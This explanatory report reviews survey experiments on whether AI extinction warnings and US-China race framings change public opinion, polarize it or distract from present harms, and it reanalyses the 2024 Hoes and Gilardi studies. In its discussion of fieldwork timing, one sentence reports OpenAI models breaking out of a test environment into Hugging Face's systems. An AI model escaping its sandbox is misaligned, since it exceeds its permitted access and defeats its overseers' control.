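# Experimental evidence on how AI fear and race framings affect public judgment

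## Three urgent messages about AI and the questions asked of them

Since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, scientists, companies, campaigners and governments have given the public short, urgent messages about artificial intelligence (AI). One common message is that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Another is that the United States must build the technology before China does. Many academics respond by warning that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Political scientists and psychologists study such messages as framings, ways of presenting an issue that make some considerations stand out over others. They want to know whether the messages change what people believe and which policies they support, and whether urgency does damage by dividing the political parties, pushing people toward the opposite view, or discouraging careful thought.

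### Where the messages come from

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won computing's Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. The organisers wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and said they hoped to "open up discussion". An extinction-risk appeal is any message that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

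The Center for AI Safety's statement proposes no policy beyond making extinction risk a priority, and the press release includes a plea to deal with harms that people already feel. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, has tied the same fear to demands. In March 2023 it called for a pause in training powerful AI systems, and on 22 October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly backed it. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that it had meant its own statement to establish a consensus about risk, while the institute had called for action in its letters. Experimenters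 have to separate belief in the risk from support for a policy, because a person may accept that extinction is a risk and still reject a ban.

The race framing is older. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, just after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI took a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". (Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, so its history of the race framing comes from a party with a view.)

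The US government took up the same language in July 2025, when the Trump administration released a national strategy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), also compares the contest to the space race and describes winning it as "imperative". The law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* reproduces the official announcement, in which the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said: "We are moving with urgency". The administration wanted to remove regulation that slows private companies and to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also promised to watch for unforeseen risks, much as the Center for AI Safety acknowledged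 present harms.

Extinction-risk appeals and race framings both describe a loss that might be impossible to reverse and ask for action before it is too late. Yet people who fear extinction mostly conclude that developers should slow down, or at least be able to, while people who fear losing to China conclude that American developers should speed up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. They did not yet ask for a slowdown itself, and their request faced the old belief that a pause would give China the advantage, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were backing a coordinated slowdown, but Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes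 his refusal to the competition with China.

The fear and race messages are not completely opposed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has also called for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, arguing that China could otherwise overtake the United States militarily. The Biden administration used the idea of a race to justify restricting chip exports, while the Trump administration uses it to justify fewer rules at home. Researchers who test a race message therefore have to choose which version to use.

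The best-known version of the complaint about distraction is a late June 2023 editorial in *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who took issue with it, quotes its verdict that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). The editors also suspected that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had already urged readers to concentrate on the "problems of today" two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. An essay in *Scientific American* went further and accused corporate laboratories of misdirecting regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

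Price replies that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. He sees no reason why people should not care about both near and distant risks. His argument is about what people ought to attend to, and it leaves open whether hearing about extinction makes them care less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this factual claim the distraction hypothesis. A survey of the public can test this part of the complaint, but other evidence is needed to tell whether regulators use their time differently or investors use their money differently.

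### How a survey experiment works

Suppose researchers ask 2,000 Americans whether the government should license companies before they train the most powerful AI systems. (The numbers are invented.) Half of them, chosen at random, first read a short article about extinction. The other half, the control group, answer without reading anything. If 65 per cent of the readers and 60 per cent of the control group favour licensing, the treatment effect is the difference, 5 percentage points.

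Random assignment lets the researchers attribute those 5 points to the article. People who choose to read about AI and extinction probably differ from people who don't in age, politics and how worried they already were. Random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly across both groups. If the control group reads nothing, the 5 points may include the effect of thinking about AI at all. Giving the control group a neutral article about AI better isolates the effect of the alarming content.

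Because the groups are only roughly even, chance could account for part of the 5-point difference, and the confidence interval shows the size of that uncertainty. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to about 9 points. If the researchers repeated the survey many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the researchers would normally say that the article raised support, though the rise could be trivial or fairly large.

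Most studies ask more than one question, which raises the chance of a false finding. Researchers usually report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they saw if the message had no effect, and treat a value below 0.05 as a finding. At that threshold, about one in twenty tests of a message with no effect will produce a false finding. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses over three experiments, which would have produced three or four false findings on average if no message had any effect. To guard against this, they preregistered the hypotheses, meaning they filed them publicly before collecting data, so they could not later pick whichever came out well. They also adjusted the p-values upward for the number of tests, which raised one effect's p-value from 0.02 to 0.22.

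A result that misses the significance threshold does not show that a message had no effect. If the licensing study had only 100 people in each group and found a difference of 1 point, the interval would run from about −13 to 15 points, which is compatible with a strong effect in either direction. With 5,000 people in each group, the same difference would have an interval from about −1 to 3. If the researchers had declared beforehand that anything up to 3 points was too small to matter, they could claim that the message made no meaningful difference. This is called equivalence testing, and it is important for the distraction hypothesis, where the reassuring answer is that there was no effect.

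### What would count as polarization, backfire or crowding out

Polarization here means that a message widens the gap between groups, usually Republicans and Democrats. Splitting the same 2,000 respondents evenly by party would give 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats.

| Group | Support without the message | Support after the message | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70% | 78% | +8 |
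| Republicans | 50% | 52% | +2 |
| All | 60% | 65% | +5 |

The parties were already 20 points apart in the control group, and they were 26 points apart among people who read the message. This 6-point increase, which is the difference between the two parties' treatment effects, measures polarization. Its confidence interval runs from about −2 to 14, so it is unclear from this study whether the message polarized anyone. An estimate of the change in the gap is only half as precise as an estimate of the average effect, so researchers would need about four times as many respondents to estimate it equally well. The rise among Democrats is statistically significant and the rise among Republicans is not, but this does not show that the message divided the parties, because it does not test the difference between the two rises.

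A message backfires when it moves people away from the position it argues for. In the example, support would have to fall, say from 50 to 42 per cent among Republicans, with the whole confidence interval for the change below zero. If support rose by 8 points among Democrats, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that nobody had reacted. Polarization can also occur without backfire, as in the table, where both parties move towards licensing but one moves faster. Researchers who test enough subgroups will find a backfire somewhere by chance, which is a good reason to name the subgroups in advance. They also need to name the position in advance. Somebody who reads the 2023 sentence on extinction and still opposes a pause has not moved against the sentence's position, since its signatories did not ask for a pause. Because each respondent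 answers under only one condition, the experiment shows how groups differ on average but cannot identify the individuals who moved away from the message.

Crowding out deliberation is the hardest of these to pin down. A message does this when it makes people less willing or less able to weigh evidence, counterarguments and trade-offs. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, made a related criticism of the race framing when she told Transformer that it "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". She was speaking of governments, whereas a survey can measure the effect only on individuals. Researchers could offer respondents four articles, two for licensing and two against, and count how many they open that oppose their own view. They could also ask people to name a drawback of the policy they prefer, or to rate one strong and one weak argument and see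 whether they still tell them apart. Lower scores than the control group's on such measures would be evidence of crowding out. Whether opinions changed would not settle the question, because people may change their minds by thinking hard, and a message may stop someone from reconsidering a view they already hold.

Researchers also need to be careful when testing whether messages about extinction distract people from other risks. If they ask people to rank risks, moving extinction up necessarily moves another risk down, even if people are no less concerned about it. Separate ratings avoid this because concern about extinction and other risks can rise together.

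### Standing weaknesses of the method

Respondents read the message once, for a minute or two. Hoes and Gilardi showed each treated participant five headlines with their opening lines. A single reading may understate the effect of a real campaign, which repeats its message for months through friends, broadcasters and politicians. It may also overstate the effect, because respondents answer while the text is fresh, and only a follow-up survey weeks later can show how much of the change lasts. The messages are also more uniform than real ones. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite actual headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that style and ideological slant would not differ between groups. This is a sound way to isolate content, but it removes the sender, and a warning from Trump may divide the parties quite differently from the same warning from a Democratic senator.

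Some respondents guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. A person who reads about extinction and is immediately asked about AI regulation can easily spot the connection. Researchers can disguise the study's purpose, mix in unrelated questions or ask the key questions in a later survey, but none of these removes the problem entirely.

The control group has also heard about the risk of extinction from AI and the AI race with China since at least 2023, so the experiment measures the effect of one more message. If the news has already persuaded everyone whom such a message could persuade, the treatment effect will be near zero even though the message has been powerful. The date of the fieldwork therefore matters. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people between February and June 2024, two years before OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment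 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People reading the same headlines now would have already seen different news about AI.

Nearly all of these studies record what people say, and ticking a box for regulation is easier than voting on the issue, giving money or calling a legislator. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, although signing one in an online survey still takes little effort. After their first experiment, they realised that their question about what AI was "capable of causing" combined how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about the two separately in the next. Their participants were volunteers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and they balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Such a sample can give a fair estimate of the difference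 between two groups, but it is a poor guide to what share of the whole country holds an opinion.

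## What research on fear appeals and climate emergency messages predicts

A fear appeal is a message that describes the harm people face if they ignore its advice. Researchers tested fear appeals for decades before anyone tested them in messages about AI, mostly to persuade people to stop smoking, use condoms or get vaccinated. Climate campaigns later provided a closer parallel to AI because they warn of a global danger that nobody can avert alone. Research on these messages has produced several theories that make conflicting predictions about how the public will react to talk of extinction.

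### Threat and remedy

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, someone reading a leaflet about tetanus first judges how bad the disease is and how likely she is to catch it. If the threat seems trivial, she ignores the leaflet. If it alarms her, she considers whether the vaccine works (response efficacy) and whether she can get it (self-efficacy). If she believes both, she tries to control the danger by getting vaccinated. Otherwise she tries to control her fear, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the leaflet exaggerates. If this holds for AI, a warning of extinction that offers no workable remedy should lead people to dismiss the risk.

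Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this and other theories with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. They gathered 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and recorded attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The pooled effect was 0.29 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, a shift of 0.29 would move about 11 people in 100.)

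| Fear appeals | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement that the remedy works or is feasible | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending something people must repeat | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Tested on university students | 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.43 |
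| Tested on the general population | 0.14 | 0.00 to 0.29 |

These figures support a mild version of Witte's theory and contradict a stronger one. Adding a remedy roughly doubled a warning's effect, but people who read a warning without one still moved towards its recommendation. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, they found no difference in effect between highly and moderately frightening messages. A campaigner who has already alarmed people may therefore gain nothing by alarming them more.

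Researchers measured how afraid people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples, so they mostly inferred that fear caused the effects. The effect on the general population, which matters most for public opinion about AI, was half the overall average, and its interval reaches zero. Results also varied across samples more than chance would produce, so the effect for a new topic could be far from the average.

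*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Messages saying that the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that left this out. Telling people they were capable of the action made no detectable difference. Only one experiment varied the two kinds of reassurance independently, so the contrast between them rests mainly on comparisons between different studies.

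These results may not carry over to AI, because four in five of the messages concerned health. Messages about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while the 11 comparisons on environmental and social concerns averaged 0.06. AI policy looks more like the second group, since individuals can't protect themselves with a single appointment.

Fear appeals also change intentions more easily than behavior. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article recorded whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart made no difference. Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals deserve their popularity. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, opponents such as Kok and colleagues argue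 that fear triggers defensive reactions and persuades only in very rare cases.

### The finite pool of worry

The distraction hypothesis comes from research on environmental concern. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that as they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The 2008 recession seemed to support this idea. Some researchers found that economic trouble displaced concern about the climate, and that this appeared as doubt about whether climate change was real or serious.

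The Covid-19 pandemic offered a much harsher test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and a second survey of 1,858 of the same people in June 2020, three months into lockdown. If worry were finite, climate concern should have fallen sharply between the two surveys.

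Concern about climate change barely moved. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious it was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans caused it. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid-19, though the two were level when the question was about the United Kingdom.

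Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets and found that the share mentioning "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent during it. Attention can therefore shift substantially while concern stays stable, which matters because critics of extinction talk usually complain about its effect on attention.

The British study was a before-and-after comparison with no control group, because the pandemic affected everyone. The 14 months it covered also included school climate strikes, Australian wildfires and a legal commitment to net-zero emissions, any of which might have kept concern high. The researchers thought these events were unlikely to explain the result, since only about 3 per cent of respondents said that they or a relative had joined a strike, and having heard about such events was not associated with any change in how serious people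 thought the problem was. However, the survey questions asked how serious and how real climate change was, which differs from asking how much people worried about it.

Later work has not settled whether one worry pushes out another. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, describes the evidence as mixed. It cites some studies that found climate worry fell during the pandemic and others that found it falls during armed conflicts. In *Risk Perception of the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, by contrast, people who were more emotionally affected by the pandemic also rated the risks of climate change higher. This correlation may arise because some people are more anxious about everything, but it would still be odd if one worry regularly pushed out another.

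### Reminders of death

People know they will die, and according to terror management theory, they keep the thought away by investing in a worldview, such as a religion or a nation, that gives life lasting meaning. Reminders of death should therefore make them defend that worldview harder and judge its critics more harshly. Some campaigners cite the theory as a reason not to talk about extinction. On this reasoning, a message meant to unite humanity against a common danger could instead strengthen national loyalties, and an American who reads that AI may kill everyone could become more eager to beat China.

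In 1994 Jeff Greenberg and colleagues ran an experiment that became a model for the field. They asked some American participants to reflect on their own deaths, then had everyone assess two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had thought about death preferred the pro-American writer more strongly than the control group did. Researchers later reported similar effects in hundreds of studies.

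Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report on Many Labs 4, in which 21 American laboratories tried to repeat that experiment. Half the laboratories, chosen at random, designed their own version from the published article, and the other half followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with the original researchers' help. The organisers wanted to learn whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they could not find out because neither group reproduced the effect. Across more than 2,200 participants, the pooled difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

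The data come from September 2016 to May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election, and one of the original researchers had said that they would not run the study at such a time. Klein and colleagues accept that death reminders might affect people only in certain political climates, but say the field needs a convincing demonstration of the basic effect before anyone can be confident in it. Bayesian Spectacles, a statistics blog, reported a reanalysis that varied the statistical assumptions and the studies included, and most versions gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed replications, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 Americans online. Both used national patriotism as the outcome.

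The theory's claim that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025) found this effect in a study of 3,447 participants across 22 laboratories in 11 countries, and it was stronger when measured without a delay. An extinction-risk appeal therefore probably does make people think about death, but the replications have not shown that these thoughts lead people to defend their country. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who pooled older persuasion research, included 89 samples in which the message used the word "death". They found no support for any of the theory's predictions about when this would strengthen or weaken a fear appeal.

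### Climate emergency messages

In 2019 *The Guardian* announced that it would write "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown" in place of "climate change". USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”* quotes the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, explaining that the old phrase "sounds rather passive and gentle". Campaigners choosing between "AI risk" and "human extinction" face a similar decision.

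Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested how people respond to the terms "climate change", "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" in news tweets. They showed 2,333 people invented tweets attributed to the Associated Press, each with one of the terms, a headline, a picture and an opening line. The tweets covered the effects of climate change, actions against it or both. Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) reports that the choice of term did not affect fear, hope, belief that people can solve the problem together, support for policy or intended political action. "Emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less newsworthy.

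With nearly 800 people per term, the study could usually detect a shift of roughly 0.15 standard deviations, so it would probably have detected a sizeable effect. It could not measure how a newspaper's choice of words affects readers over years.

The subject of the tweets mattered more. Compared with news about solutions, news about the effects of climate change raised fear and lowered people's belief that action could succeed, according to the New Statesman (2021). This resembles the combination of more threat and less faith in the remedy that leads to denial in Witte's model, though policy support did not fall when the wording became more alarming. National Observer (2024) describes a later study by Wändi Bruine de Bruin at the University of Southern California as consistent with these results. Her team found that people were more familiar with "climate change" than with "climate emergency".

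*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger comparison, with 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One of the 11, which they called "doom and gloom", was a bleak account of the consequences of climate change. Afterwards participants reported their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the team paid for a real tree for every page they finished.

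The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, the largest gain of the 11 interventions, but it reduced tree planting. Several other interventions also reduced planting, and none increased it. The largest gains in belief and policy support came from other interventions and were 2.3 and 2.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

Time may explain the fall in planting. The interventions that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, and participants may have had limited time for the survey. When the team adjusted for this, five interventions increased planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them. The researchers also suggest that people who have just read about an overwhelming problem may see planting a few trees as futile, which would fit Witte's theory. They could not tell which explanation was right. The study is a reason not to judge AI messages by a single outcome,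 since a campaign that counted only shares would have considered the gloomy message a success even though people who read it planted fewer trees.

The message's effect also depended on what people already believed. It lowered support for climate policy among participants with low to moderate prior belief in climate change. The team estimated prior belief with a statistical model, because asking everyone beforehand might have influenced their later answers. Average belief was about 86 out of 100, so these participants were a minority, but they were the people a persuader would most want to reach.

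### The dispute over backfire

Political scientists first debated backfire in research on corrections of false claims. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a misleading statement, which some of the articles corrected. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction when the United States invaded became more likely to believe that it did. The finding became well known, and many people took it to mean that facts make partisans hold their views more firmly.

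Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the backfire effect on a much larger scale. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they reported five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 contested issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely on them. They concluded that no correction reliably produced it. On average, people moved towards the facts, even when the facts reflected badly on their own side. Nyhan largely came to agree, writing in a 2021 review that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, and that the bigger problem is that the gains fade or are outweighed by cues from politicians and the media.

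This debate bears only indirectly on extinction-risk appeals, because a correction contradicts something a person already believes, and many people who read about AI and extinction have no firm belief to contradict. Some studies of frightening messages have also found backfire effects. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a later experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, increased the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Grist, a climate news magazine, mentions a 2020 study in Taiwan in which the phrase "climate crisis" backfired among conservatives. Feldman and Hart did not find this effect in their own experiment.

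Some of these cases may be chance results of subgroup testing, but the people who responded in the opposite way to the one intended usually doubted the message's premise to begin with. This evidence falls well short of showing a general backlash against scary messages.

### What to expect from messages about AI

Judging by past fear appeals, an extinction-risk appeal should move the public slightly towards whatever it recommends. The general-population figure of 0.14 standard deviations would mean 5 or 6 points on an evenly split question. The environmental figure of 0.06 would mean about 2 points, which an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss. A message should do better if it names a policy and gives a reason to think it would work. By that standard, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence has an advantage over the one-sentence statement of 2023.

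The pandemic evidence suggests that hearing about extinction will not make people much less concerned about present harms. The comparison is imperfect because Covid-19 and climate change are separate problems, while extinction and biased hiring software are both complaints about AI. A frightening story about extinction could easily make people warier of biased software instead of distracting them from it. Hoes and Gilardi directly tested how extinction warnings affect concern about present harms. The failed replications of terror management theory leave little reason to expect that an extinction warning will make Americans more nationalistic, though an experimenter could easily check by adding a question about China.

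Forecasts like these deserve modest confidence. In an experiment linked to the 63-country study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting when compared with simple rules such as assuming no effect.

AI is also a less familiar threat than smoking or climate change, so the predictions could be wrong. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people, and that attitudes grow more stable as people get to know a subject. Views about AI have had less time to settle, so a single message might shift them further than the climate studies imply, and a rival message might shift them back just as easily.

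People have no obvious way to protect themselves from a superintelligent machine, as smokers can protect themselves by quitting. The available remedies are laws and treaties, which citizens can influence by voting, signing petitions or complaining. Under Witte's theory, this should make denial more likely. But a survey question about regulation gives frightened respondents an easy way to act on their fear, so experiments that measure only survey answers may make extinction appeals look more effective than they would be at getting people to attend a meeting.

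Party loyalties have also been weaker on AI. Americans have heard their parties disagree about climate change for decades, which gives many of them a reason to reject a warning before reading it. Both parties have used the race framing, and warnings about extinction were not originally tied to either. Messages about AI should therefore meet less partisan resistance, and so cause less polarization and backfire. This may not last, because Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow AI development gives Republicans a clear cue. If Nyhan is right about the power of such cues, experiments from 2023 or 2024 may understate how much the same warning would divide the parties now.

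## Experiments on whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, theirs were the first systematic data on whether people stay alert to present threats after reading apocalyptic warnings.

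### How the three experiments worked

Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies, and nobody took part in more than one. The first began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. Each study had four groups. One read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms AI is causing now, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines roughly match three of the narratives that Gilardi and four other researchers described in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises. The headlines about benefits correspond to the "effective accelerationist" view that the gains from fast development outweigh minimal risks.

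Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. For capability, they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. For likelihood, they judged whether the outcome would occur within ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it did. Study 1 measured only capability, Study 2 measured likelihood and impact instead, and Study 3 measured all three.

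Hoes and Gilardi also checked that respondents treated extinction and present harms as different subjects, since otherwise it would make little sense to test whether worry about one displaces worry about the other. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to rise and fall together, and answers about the two kinds of risk formed separate clusters.

### What the headlines changed

The table gives Hoes and Gilardi's estimates of how far the extinction headlines moved the average answer, compared with the control group.

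| What respondents rated | Study | Scale | Effect, in points | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
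| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines alarmed people about extinction, raising their rating of AI's capability of causing it by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both studies that measured that rating. This matters for interpreting the rest of the table, because headlines that hadn't alarmed readers would have been unlikely to distract them from present harms.

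In six of the seven estimates for immediate harms, people who had read about extinction rated those harms slightly higher than the control group did. In Study 1 this increase was about two-thirds as large as the effect on extinction itself. That fits the idea that one frightening story about AI makes people warier of AI in general. But of these six estimates, only the one from Study 1 stays significant after adjustment, and it comes from the ambiguous capability question.

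In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, equivalent to 42 in every 100 people lowering their answer by one point. This fits poorly with the unqualified claim in the article's title that extinction narratives do not distract. The same readers rated those harms 0.36 points more likely to happen. After thinking about the end of humanity, people might find a biased hiring tool both more plausible and less serious by contrast. But the evidence for the increase in likelihood is weak after adjustment, so that increase may be noise.

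Whatever they had read, participants in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich statement that people are "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes. That goes a little beyond the data, because respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same. The difference in worry mostly reflects how probable they thought the harms were. Oddly, they rated threats to humanity's existence as no more significant than bias or job losses. Some may have rated the scenario as less bad because they didn't believe it would happen. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ordering in message tests, with extinction the weakest theme and jobs and children the strongest.

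### How large a distraction the results rule out

Study 3 did not reproduce the fall in perceived impact. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points (p = 0.45). Readers can calculate the confidence interval from these two numbers to see which effects the result rules out.

A p-value of 0.45 means the estimate of 0.11 is about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.15. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −0.18 to 0.40.

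The data are therefore consistent with a moderate rise in concern, no change or a small fall. They count against any fall larger than 0.18 points, or 2 per cent of the scale's range. If answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which would be ordinary for a ten-point scale, a 0.18-point fall would be about 0.07 standard deviations, or about a quarter of the overall average effect of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. The same arithmetic for likelihood in Study 3 gives an interval from about −0.18 to 0.32. The results of Study 3 alone are very hard to reconcile with a large distraction effect after one reading.

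Study 2's p-value was below 0.005, which implies a standard error of at most 0.15 and a confidence interval no wider than about −0.71 to −0.13. The two studies' estimates differ by 0.53 points, or about two and a half standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. Averaging the two estimates equally gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with an interval from about −0.36 to 0.05. This suggests that extinction talk is somewhat more likely than not to distract slightly from present harms, at least as measured by perceived impact.

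Averaging the two studies may be a mistake because their designs differed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and all those in Study 3 were American. Hoes and Gilardi do not give separate effects by country in the article, so a reader cannot tell whether the British respondents produced the fall. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. In Study 3 everyone rated all the statements in random order. This gives steadier measurements, but it means that people in the control group also considered statements about AI catastrophe, and many would have done so before rating the impact of immediate harms. If extinction makes other harms look small by contrast, these statements could have had that effect on the control group too, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

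The adjustment for multiple tests also favours the reassuring conclusion. It raised the p-value for the 0.42-point fall from below 0.005 to 0.051, just over the usual threshold. The adjustment reduces the risk of false findings but makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect, which is the greater worry for someone who fears distraction. Hoes and Gilardi could have addressed this worry with an equivalence test, but they report none in the article. They word their conclusion more carefully in the results section than in the title, writing that they found no "consistent evidence" that extinction narratives "systematically distract" from immediate harms.

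Critics worry that coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page, for example, has less room there for a story about biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi's comparison with a control group that read nothing also does not quite test this. A closer test would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, and they chart the ratings of all four groups in Study 3, but they do not estimate the difference between these two. If headlines about bias raise concern about bias more than headlines about extinction do, replacing bias headlines with extinction headlines would leave readers less concerned about bias than they would otherwise have been, even though neither lowers concern below the level of people who read no headlines.

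### Outcomes missing from the article

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. Nine are ratings of capability, likelihood and impact for existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The article gives no estimates for the other ten, which include signing a petition for responsible AI development, support for AI governance and policies, the importance of other societal issues, and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. The data and code are public on Harvard Dataverse, so anyone can compute the missing results.

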